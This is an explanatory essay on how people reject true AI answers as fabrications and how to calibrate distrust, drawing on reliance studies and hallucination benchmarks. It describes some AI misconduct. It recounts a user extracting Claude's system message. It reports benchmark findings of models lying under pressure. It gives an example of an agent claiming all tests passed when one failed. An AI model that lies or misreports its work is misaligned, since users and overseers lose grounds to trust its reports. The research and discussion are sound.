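# When true AI answers are rejected as fabrications, and how much to distrust an AI system

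## What it means to reject a true answer as invented

Chatbots and similar AI systems sometimes present a falsehood as fact or cite a source that does not exist. This is usually called a hallucination, or fabrication. Most regular users know that it happens, and as a result they sometimes dismiss a true answer as invented, which is a false accusation. This is the reverse of the more familiar mistake of believing a wrong answer, and it is harder to notice because someone who has dismissed an answer rarely learns that it was right.

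In a well-documented case from late 2025, Richard Weiss, an "AI tinkerer" (Tangermann, *Anthropic’s “Soul Overview” for Claude Has Leaked*), was trying to extract the system message of Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic had just released. A system message is the set of instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. Part of the output was labeled "soul_overview". When Weiss asked for that part in full, the model produced a text of roughly 11,000 words about the values and conduct Anthropic wants from Claude.

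Weiss had good reason to be suspicious. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) quotes him as saying that Claude models since Claude 4 had tended to hallucinate sections of their system message, and that anyone who uses such models a lot would at first assume the new text was another hallucination. Weiss then regenerated the response ten times, and the only difference was one dropped parenthetical. Such consistency does not prove that a text is true, but it was odd enough to make him look further. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's 'Soul'* reports that Reddit users got snippets with identical wording. In early December, Amanda Askell, a philosopher on Anthropic's technical staff, confirmed that the text was "based on a real document" and that the company had trained Claude on it. She added that such extractions are not always completely accurate,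 though most are faithful to the original. Anthropic published the full document in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that it was more than 35,000 tokens (word fragments) long, far longer than the 14,000 or so that Weiss had recovered.

*We Called a Real Release a Hallucination* (Churchill, 2026) describes a smaller case in which the author's own company, Workloft, made the mistake. Workloft has a cheap language model read the morning news and pass on a short list. On 29 August 2026 the list included the Model Hardware Standard, described as a new Anthropic specification that lets AI agents operate laboratory and factory equipment. It had reportedly cut the time needed to re-lock a quantum computer's laser from 150 seconds to 6. The firm decided that this "smells hallucinated", because physical hardware seemed unlike Anthropic and the laser figure looked like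 something a model would stitch together from plausible fragments.

The firm then opened the source and found that the release was real. Anthropic had announced it two days before, and Forlini (2026) had covered it in *Fortune* the same day. QuEra (2026), which builds the quantum computer, also confirmed the detail about the laser, stating that the AI agent's control logic recovered it in seconds where an expert needs minutes.

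Churchill adds in a note that the firm's triage agent, itself a language model, wrongly rejected a true report that another model had passed on. His explanation is that a model can't reliably identify what is real after its training data ends, so it cannot tell a recent event from an invented one. That is plausible, and it fits an earlier incident at the firm, when a panel of models rejected a real research finding because its dates looked like science fiction. The false rejections stopped once the firm supplied the current date. Still, this is one company's account of its own mistakes, and it includes no figure for how often its agent judges such cases correctly.

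The soul document case shows that a suspicion can be reasonable given a system's track record and still be wrong about a particular answer. Weiss suspected fabrication and investigated, without accusing anyone. The Workloft case did involve a verdict, which rested on how odd the details sounded. Neither case shows how common the mistake is. Both reached the public because somebody checked and the result made a good story. Cases tend to go unreported when a user rejects a true answer and never checks, or rightly rejects a false one and has little to write about.

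### The two mistakes and their older names

Counting these cases would require a way to classify them. The usual scheme, which Liao uses in *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, has four categories, based on whether an AI output is good or bad and whether the person adopts or rejects it. Here is the scheme applied to factual answers.

| | The user accepts the answer | The user rejects the answer |
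|---|---|---|
| **The answer is true** | Correct acceptance | False accusation, if the user's ground is that the system made it up (a form of under-reliance) |
| **The answer is false** | Accepted error (over-reliance) | Correct rejection |

Microsoft's *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (2024), a review of about 50 papers, defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. It warns that failing at either can make people and AI perform poorly together or lead people to abandon the product.

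Real answers don't always fit neatly into these boxes. A long answer can be mostly true, as Weiss's extracted text was by Askell's account. A user can also wait before accepting or rejecting an answer. Willison had seen the soul document some days before Askell spoke, but held off writing about it because nobody had confirmed it. The text turned out to be real, so waiting only delayed his writing by a few days, and he would have had nothing to retract if it had been fake.

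The two mistakes are much older than chatbots. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), a study of pilots, plant operators and others who work with machines, named them *misuse* and *disuse*, terms researchers still use. Misuse is relying too much on an automated aid and following it when it is wrong. Disuse is neglecting or rejecting an aid that would have given a better result. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why people rely on machines, gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit.

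A false accusation is one route to disuse, though a person may also ignore a correct answer from habit or never open the tool at all. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse in the systems they reviewed. People learn to ignore a warning that keeps sounding for no reason, and designers often cause this by forgetting the base rate, meaning how common the fault is. If real faults are rare, even a fairly good detector will produce mostly false alarms when its designers set it to react to every faint sign. With AI answers, the user is the detector, and the base rate is the share of answers that are wrong for a given system on a given kind of question. If that share is small, a user who reacts to every faint sign of invention will often be wrong.

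### What "it made that up" can mean

People who say a chatbot made something up may mean that the answer is false, that nobody has confirmed it, or that the system is lying. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Whether an answer is false depends on the facts, not on whether the user has verified it. The text that Weiss extracted was unverified until Askell confirmed it, but it was already genuine. Treating "I cannot confirm this" as "this is false" is probably the easiest way to make a false accusation, because it can happen whenever a user has not yet checked.

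An AI system is honest if it reports what its own information supports and does not set out to mislead, so an honest system can still be mistaken. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for this distinction. It puts a model under pressure to assert something false, for instance by requesting a text that a false claim would help, and separately asks about the same fact in neutral terms. It treats consistent answers to the neutral questions as the model's belief. A belief that contradicts the facts counts as an inaccuracy, while a statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, so a well-informed model can still be dishonest.

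Their results suggest that accuracy and honesty don't necessarily rise together. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (minus 0.60). Ren and colleagues list lying rates for ten models, ranging from 27% to 63%. These were early-2025 models answering prompts written to induce lies, so the percentages are a poor guide to what happens when someone asks an ordinary question. The correlations matter more here because they mean that a good record on facts doesn't show that a system is honest.

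In *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a user cannot establish dishonesty from a wrong answer alone. They define an "honesty bug" as an explicit claim that conflicts with the system's own judgement at the time, in a setting that calls for faithful reporting. A model that invents a reference and judges it to be real has produced a falsehood but no honesty bug. In their other example, an AI agent runs a set of software tests, one of which fails, and then reports that all of them passed. If the failure appears in the agent's recorded reasoning just before the report, that is evidence of dishonesty. Without such a record, the report is still wrong, but the honesty verdict is "inconclusive". Most people who use a chatbot see only an answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning, which Xiao and colleagues do not accept as direct evidence, so the verdict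 in these cases will nearly always be inconclusive.

True statements can also mislead. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, borrow an example from the linguistic literature. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him the night before. On their account, an act is honest insofar as it gives the other person real reasons to trust the speaker to cooperate, and Mary's reply does the opposite. Xiao and colleagues exclude implied claims and omissions like hers from their definition to keep its boundary clear. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also hold that honesty in the full sense applies only to systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons, which would make much talk of lying chatbots misplaced, however the chatbots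 behave.

AI systems can still be dishonest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the leading models hallucinate less than they did, but that researchers have also documented distinct incidents of strategic dishonesty, in which a system gives false information to further some other goal. The difference matters to a user mainly because it affects which other answers to doubt. An honest mistake about an obscure birthday is a reason to doubt the system's answers about other obscure birthdays, while a lie is a reason to doubt any answer where the system might gain by misreporting, even on subjects it usually gets right.

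### Why a model can be fluent and wrong

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". People usually hesitate when they do not know something, but models often do not. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it did not know.

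Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The model learns constantly recurring features well, such as spelling, grammar and the usual wording of a sentence about someone's birth. A particular person's birthday follows no pattern, so if it is missing from the training text, the model cannot work it out from the rest. But the model has still learned what a birthday looks like, so it produces a well-formed date. For each person, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

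Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this mathematically. In a simplified setting, the rate of hallucination after pretraining is at least about as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. Models rarely hallucinate about country capitals, which appear many times. The result covers models that have only been pretrained. Developers then train them further, partly to remove such errors, and reduce them considerably.

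Kalai and colleagues argue that the remaining false answers persist because of how developers score their models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. OpenAI's results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how misleading such a score can be. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model scores higher on accuracy even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

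*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two other explanations. One is a mathematical argument that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The other is the observation that human raters, whose judgements shape later training, prefer responses that agree with them. OpenAI argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer. This conflicts with the mathematical argument less than it seems to, because in that argument a hallucination is any mismatch with the correct output, while OpenAI counts only false statements.

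Polished writing is little help in judging whether an AI answer is true. Smooth sentences and exact-looking dates come from the patterns that models learn best, so they appear in both true and false answers. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) similarly notes that convincing, human-like text makes hallucinations particularly hard to detect in practice. Strangeness may also be a poor guide. A system that has learned to produce likely text should tend to invent likely things, which counts against the reasoning for rejecting the quantum laser. This is an inference from how the models work, not a measured result.

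*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that some researchers call a statement a hallucination when it has no grounding in the training data or the user's prompt. By that definition, a lucky guess is a hallucination. If a model with no information about someone's birthday answers 10 September, it will be right about once in 365 tries. When it is right, a user who objects that the system made the date up is correct about where the answer came from but wrong to conclude that it is false. Under the more common definition, which requires a hallucination to be false, the lucky guess is not a hallucination, and rejecting it as one is a false accusation.

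### Calibrated trust, skill and suspicion

If users can tell so little from how an answer reads, they have to judge it partly by how much they already trust the system. Lee and See define trust as the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal in an uncertain situation. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is how the person then acts. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. In their terms, trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust and leads to misuse, while trust that falls short of it is distrust and leads to disuse.

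A single overall level of trust is not enough, however. Lee and See also ask how finely trust follows differences in capability, both between a system's functions and from one moment to the next. Someone who moderately trusts a chatbot on both capital cities and obscure birthdays might have the right level of trust on average, but far too little on the capitals and far too much on the birthdays. In everyday speech, distrust can also be well placed, and calibrated distrust matches the actual chance of error for each answer.

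Two things determine how close a user comes to that ideal, and both apply to a cashier deciding which banknotes to refuse as forgeries. The first is *discrimination*, the skill of telling real notes from forged ones, for example by the feel of the paper and the position of the watermark. The second is the *threshold of suspicion*, which is how doubtful a note must look before the cashier refuses it. If the manager announces that forged fifties are going round, the cashier starts refusing notes that would have passed the day before. The cashier catches more forgeries but also turns away more customers whose money is good, because the cashier is more suspicious but no better at telling the notes apart. An hour's training with the watermark could reduce both mistakes, so that the cashier accepts fewer forgeries and refuses fewer real notes.

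Researchers have formal measures for each of the two, and older findings on automation suggest that one can change without the other. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman with people who scored high or low on a scale of complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the high scorers detected 53% of its failures and the low scorers 19%. Lee and See call the result unexpected and compare it with studies of trust between people, in which trusting individuals are no more gullible than others and are better at judging whom to trust. This is one condition of one experiment, but it is evidence against the idea that a suspicious temperament makes people good at detecting failures.

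People have some ability to tell true answers from false ones when the answers come from a language model. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 participants a mix of verified and hallucinated AI responses. The researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write false counterparts to verified answers, so that topic and format would not give the hallucinations away. Participants rated the hallucinations as less accurate overall. Those with a strong need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity, were less able to tell the two kinds apart. Telling these participants to be more suspicious of everything would lead them to reject more of the verified answers as well as more of the hallucinations.

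## How often people reject right answers and accept wrong ones

In most experiments with chatbots, people accept wrong answers far more readily than they reject right ones. Doctors who get a short verdict from an AI system often do the opposite. Which mistake a reader is more likely to make depends largely on what they already believe and how the answer is presented.

Most of the studies below measure the two mistakes in roughly the same way. A participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final one. When the participant's first answer differs from the AI's, the researchers record whether the participant switches. Someone who keeps a wrong answer when the AI is right has rejected a right answer, and someone who gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one has accepted an error. The resulting percentages leave out the many cases in which the participant and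 the AI agree from the start.

### When the AI argues for its answer

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people notice that an assistant is unreliable. In the first three of four experiments, university students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and typically got about half right. Most students then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to make false statements. Depending on the student's group, the model defended the right answer in the first four conversations always, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

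In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model had to talk the student out of that answer. Some students were told the correct answer after every conversation. Of these, 67% gave in to a model that had been right four times, and 21% to a model that had been wrong four times. Among students who got no feedback, 38% gave in to the model that had always been right and 48% to the one that had always been wrong, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

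Feedback therefore let students learn how reliable the assistant had been on average, but it gave them little help in judging individual answers. Students with the best reason to trust the assistant gave up their own right answers most often.

Students were easier to sway on questions they were unsure about. In the first two experiments, average confidence on the fifth question was just over 20%. With feedback, 95% of students sided with a model that had always been right and 61% with one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, about 90% sided with the model regardless of whether it had been right or wrong.

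To compare true and false answers, Jones and colleagues pooled the first and last conversations from all four experiments, keeping only those in which the participant and the model disagreed. Participants came to accept the model's answer 81% of the time when it was true and 71% of the time when it was false, so they rejected 19% of the right answers.

Confidence made participants who were right less likely to accept a false answer, but it made little difference to those who were wrong. In the researchers' statistical model, a participant who is right accepts a false answer 82% of the time at 50% confidence and 60% of the time at 90%. A participant who is wrong accepts the true answer 83% of the time at 50% confidence and 77% of the time at 90%. A participant who is 90% confident would thus reject about 23% of right answers and accept 60% of wrong ones.

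These figures probably overstate how easily an ordinary chatbot misleads people, because the model had instructions to persuade and participants could not look anything up. But participants showed no special resistance to machines. In the fourth experiment, which recruited from the general public, they sided with a language model 83% of the time and with a human advisor 65% of the time, even though 94% of those who talked to the model guessed that it was an AI.

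The third experiment also gives the clearest evidence that the same kind of person can make either mistake. About half the students had no conversation with the AI and saw only a one-line message naming its answer, with no reasons. Over the first four questions, students without feedback who disagreed with this message rejected 75% of the true answers and accepted 32% of the false ones. Students who could discuss the question with the AI, which argued for its answer, rejected 19% of the true answers and accepted 48% of the false ones.

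### When the AI is wrong by design

A person who does not know an answer can also decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026) studied how AI advice affects that choice in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Such details seldom appear in text, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always answered the questions incorrectly.

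In one of the experiments, participants declined to answer 44% of the time without AI advice and 3% of the time with it. When no money was at stake, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. Part of that drop in correct answers must come from people who would have answered correctly on their own but accepted the AI's wrong answer.

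Financial incentives made participants somewhat more careful. In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one. When the researchers reminded them of this before each question, those with access to the AI consulted it less often, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. They also declined to answer more often, but still only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people with the same incentive but no AI.

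These experiments measure only one of the two mistakes, accepting wrong answers, because the AI gave participants almost no right answers to reject. Marcoccia and colleagues also note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes an experiment in which people could make both mistakes. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. They saw a chatbot's answer beside each question, right three times and wrong three times, and could search the web. Even so, participants still accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. Checking was largely habitual, with 82 people opening ordinary websites for every question and 63 never doing so.

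The strongest predictor of rejecting a right answer was the belief that the question was too hard for the chatbot. When participants rated a question one standard deviation harder, the odds that they accepted a right answer were about a fifth as high. For example, someone who would otherwise accept 80% of right answers would accept about 46%. When the chatbot was wrong, the same belief multiplied the odds of a correct final answer by about 2.5. Across all questions, though, it was associated with slightly lower accuracy.

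That is roughly what would happen if people became suspicious more easily. Knowing about chatbots seemed more like being better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants who were more familiar with terms such as "token" and "hallucination" did better when the chatbot was wrong, and did not do clearly worse when it was right. However, participants rated the difficulty after they had answered. Someone who had just found a website that contradicted the chatbot may have called the question hard for that reason, so the belief that a question was hard may partly be a result of rejecting the answer.

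### Doctors who reject correct diagnoses

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) recruited doctors online, 20 for each version of the study, and gave each of them 30 cases to diagnose from a list of symptoms. For each case, the doctor made a first diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage, and then made a final choice. The doctor then learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right 71% of the time, and the doctors were right 74% of the time without it.

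When their trust was low, the doctors rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% otherwise. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% otherwise. Low trust may not have caused all the extra rejections, because doctors who are very confident in their own judgement might both report low trust and rarely change their diagnoses.

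The doctors also had some reason not to change their minds. If their errors and the AI's were unrelated, the two accuracy rates imply that the AI was right in only about four out of ten disagreements, so a doctor who knew nothing else would do better by keeping the first diagnosis. But the AI's stated confidence matched its actual accuracy, and a doctor could have used it to decide when to switch.

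*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that a language model raised 46 physicians' accuracy on clinical cases from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians rejected the model's answer 36% of the time when it was right and they were wrong. They accepted its answer at nearly the same rate, 35%, when it was wrong and they were right.

Those averages combine answers that came with a supporting citation and answers that did not, and physicians treated the two very differently. Without a citation, they rejected 66% of right answers and accepted 8% of wrong ones. With a citation, they rejected 23% of right answers and accepted 65% of wrong ones. The gap between how often they accepted right and wrong answers was therefore 26 percentage points without a citation and 12 with one. Answers with and without citations may have differed in other ways, but the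 pattern suggests that citations made physicians more willing to accept answers without making them better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

| Participants and form of advice | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public, in conversation with a persuasive model (Jones and colleagues) | 19% | 71% |
| Students, one-line answer, no feedback (Jones and colleagues) | 75% | 32% |
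| Doctors, diagnosis with a confidence percentage (Srinivasan and Thomason) | 68% at low trust, 40% otherwise | 26% at high trust, 8% otherwise |
| Physicians, language model, all answers (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*) | 36% | 35% |

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites work by Jussupow and colleagues in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Novices were more likely to follow incorrect advice.

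An often-cited randomised trial from 2024 is weaker evidence of rejection than it looks. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians complex written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, and the other half had only the usual ones. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

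The trial did not measure whether physicians saw the right answers and dismissed them. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists dismissal of correct suggestions and poor prompting among several explanations that Goh and colleagues proposed but did not test. A physician who asks a badly framed question may never see the answers that gave the model its 92% score.

Later trials found clearer benefits. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a trial of 92 physicians found that GPT-4 raised scores on patient-management cases by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians work with a custom GPT system that compared its own diagnosis with the clinician's and commented on where they disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its diagnosis first and 82%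 when it went second, against 75% with traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, and the clinicians who used it did not do significantly worse. So doctors can make good use of a good model's advice, and they may be less likely to dismiss it when the system points out where they disagree. That explanation is untested, because the trial compared the whole system with traditional resources.

### Why the results point in different directions

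Expertise accounts for some of the difference, because someone who knows little about a subject has no answer of their own to defend. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 medical students, those who could use ChatGPT-4o got the main diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who could not. The students gained far more than the experienced physicians in Goh's trial, though their trial used different cases and a newer model.

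But the students who rejected three quarters of the right one-line answers were not experts. Like many of the doctors, they had a firm answer of their own and saw the AI's verdict without an argument for it. Chatbot studies usually include the model's explanation, while several of the clinical studies show only a diagnosis and perhaps a number. Some of experts' apparent stubbornness may therefore come from the lack of an explanation. A study could separate the effect of expertise from that of explanation by giving experts and novices the same advice with and without one.

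Feedback also matters, and people outside the laboratory often don't get it. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study learned the truth after every case, so they could see that the AI was wrong almost three times in ten. In ordinary practice, as *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* notes, physicians often never learn whether a diagnosis was correct. People who ask a chatbot about history or diet usually don't learn whether its answer was correct either. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people without feedback did not adjust their reliance to the assistant's record at all, so a long and seemingly good experience with a chatbot may be little evidence of how reliable it is.

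Higher stakes tend to make people more cautious, though the experiments have tested only tiny ones. Having ten cents at stake made people consult a bad adviser less, and a doctor with a real patient has much more to lose. But higher stakes could make people more suspicious of every answer without helping them judge which ones are right.

The largest difference is in how the researchers set the AI's accuracy. To study when people accept errors, they need an AI that makes many of them, and this has become harder to arrange. Yazan and colleagues planned to reuse questions that earlier chatbots had failed to answer, but current models could answer most of them, so they had to write new ones. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their six film questions on three stronger models, which all failed on the hardest question but often answered the other five correctly. Such experiments can show how people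 respond to wrong answers, but not how often people will encounter them.

The number of mistakes a person makes depends on the AI's accuracy as well as the person's habits. Suppose a user disagrees with an AI 100 times and, like the participants in the pooled conversations, rejects 19% of its right answers and accepts 71% of its wrong ones. If the AI is right in 50 of the disagreements, the user will reject about 10 right answers and accept about 36 wrong ones. If it is right in 90, the user will reject about 17 right answers and accept about 7 wrong ones. The two mistakes are equally common when the AI is right in about 79 of the 100.

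So even very trusting people can reject more right answers than they accept wrong ones, if the AI is accurate enough. This calculation assumes that their habits stay the same as the AI improves, which may not be true. It also has to use the AI's accuracy in cases where the AI and the user disagree. When the user knows the subject, that can be well below the AI's overall accuracy, as the arithmetic for the doctors shows.

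The evidence suggests that people's situation is a better first clue than their temperament to which way they tend to err. People who ask a fluent chatbot a question with no answer in mind, and never find out what was true, are more at risk of accepting errors. Professionals who have already reached a conclusion, and see the AI contradict it without explanation, are more at risk of rejecting a right answer.

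### A rejection need not be an accusation

The rejection rates in these experiments don't measure how often people wrongly accuse an AI of fabrication. A doctor can reject a correct diagnosis because the symptoms seem to fit another disease better, without thinking that the AI invented anything. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, the doctors saw only a diagnosis and a percentage, so they had no source or quotation to suspect. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that physicians' skepticism towards language models often comes from not being able to see how the model gathered the evidence for its conclusion. A physician could object to this even if they think the answer is probably true.

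*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people deal with wrong AI answers and separates three things that researchers often conflate. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking, verification is checking it, and reliance is letting it affect the decision. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, and few measured skepticism directly. A person can be skeptical of advice and still follow it, or reject it without finding anything wrong with it.

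People also have trouble telling why an AI is wrong. Jones and colleagues asked participants how likely it was that their adviser's false statements were accidental errors, and how likely that somebody had told the adviser to argue for a wrong answer. In the first experiment, participants rated the two explanations about equally likely, although the second was correct.

The rejection rates are therefore only upper limits on how often people wrongly dismiss correct answers as fabrications. If doctors reject 40% of correct diagnoses, the share they reject as fabrications can be at most 40% and may be close to zero. To find the true share, researchers would have to ask people why they rejected each answer.

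### Which mistake matters more

One could object that this attention to false accusations is misplaced, and that telling people they may be too suspicious will only make them more gullible. People in the conversation experiments accepted most of the false answers they heard, and people with access to a bad AI almost stopped admitting ignorance. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Blanchard and colleagues recount that courts in several jurisdictions have punished lawyers for filing documents with citations an AI had made up. On this view, someone who wrongly rejects an answer can usually ask a colleague or search for it, but someone who believes a false answer has no reason to look further.

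For people who use a chatbot on unfamiliar subjects and never check its answers, accepting wrong answers is probably a more urgent problem than rejecting right ones. The experiments give no evidence that these people need encouragement to believe what they read.

The claim that a false rejection does little harm is weaker. In the clinical studies, doctors counted as having rejected a right answer only if their own first diagnosis was different, and therefore wrong, so each such rejection left a doctor with a wrong diagnosis. That doctor also has no more reason to look further than someone who believed a wrong answer, because both think the question is settled.

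The objection also overlooks that people can accept a high share of an AI's wrong answers without accepting many, if the AI is rarely wrong. Most of the alarming rates come from experiments in which the researchers made the AI wrong half the time or more. When people judge a more accurate system in the same way, they accept fewer wrong answers and reject more right ones, and the rejected right answers can outnumber the accepted wrong ones. Whether they do depends on the system and the kind of question, so no general answer to the dispute is likely to hold for long.

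There is only poor evidence that general suspicion reliably stops people from accepting errors, a benefit that might justify some extra false rejections. In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, a standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students took its diagnostic advice. Another set of measures made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false statements. Descriptions of where a given system tends to fail worked better, helping people detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task.

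Telling everyone to trust AI more would likewise make people slower to suspect any answer, right or wrong. Citations seem to have had this effect on the 46 physicians, who then accepted most of the wrong answers along with most of the right ones. A radiologist who habitually overrules a good system and a student who copies whatever a chatbot writes need opposite advice about how much to trust AI, but both would benefit from knowing which kinds of answer the system they use tends to get wrong.

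## Finding the error rate of a given system on a given kind of question

Before reading an answer, a user can base their initial distrust on the base rate, the share of answers to that kind of question that the system gets wrong. Published tests roughly estimate this rate for some systems and subjects, and people can measure it themselves for questions they ask often. The main problem with the published figures is that the best-known one doesn't measure this rate.

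### What a "hallucination rate" measures

Artificial Analysis, a firm that independently tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" for many of them. The rate comes from a test of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and the current version has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis, models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list and get one attempt at each question, without web search or other tools.

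Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* grades each response as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted. It defines the hallucination rate as the number of incorrect responses divided by the total number of incorrect, partly correct and unattempted ones. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't have the right answer. Because the calculation excludes correct answers, a user can't work out from the rate alone how many of the model's answers are wrong.

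In an invented example, a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and declines 20. Its hallucination rate is 50%, because it gave wrong answers to half of the 40 questions it didn't get right. But only 20 of the 80 answers the user sees are wrong, so the chance that a given answer is wrong is 25%. If the hallucination rate were 4%, the model would give 1.6 wrong answers alongside the 60 right ones, and about 2.6% of its answers would be wrong.

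If *a* is the share of questions answered correctly and *h* is the hallucination rate, the share of the system's answers that are wrong is *h*(1 − *a*) / (*a* + *h*(1 − *a*)). This formula leaves out partly correct answers, which a user would have to judge separately.

The published rates vary widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) lists 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, a setting that lets a model reason for longer before it answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) lists 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

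The table converts the rates of four models. The figures marked "about" were calculated using the net score the firm also publishes, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

| Model and effort setting | Questions answered correctly | Hallucination rate | Given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 7% |
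| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 21% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5, but a smaller share of its answers are wrong, because it answers more questions correctly and so has fewer left to guess at. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second to Fable in correct answers, so it answers between 65% and 79% of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate is 59%, which means that between about 14% and 24% of the answers it gives on this test are wrong. Someone who took the 59% to mean that most of its answers are false would start out far too suspicious.

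A low hallucination rate can also be misread. The third-lowest rate on the firm's list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which is a very small model, judging by its name. If such a model answered only 10% of the questions correctly (an invented figure), it would answer about 7% wrongly and decline the rest, so roughly four in ten of its answers would be wrong. A low rate shows that a model usually declines when it lacks the answer, which is useful, but it is little guide to how many questions the model can answer correctly.

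### Hard questions and old figures

Even the converted figures are too high for most everyday questions, because the test is meant to be difficult. When it launched the test in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. In October 2026 the firm revised the test and removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Most models then scored lower, although they had not changed. Models will keep making many errors on a test maintained this way, however good they get.

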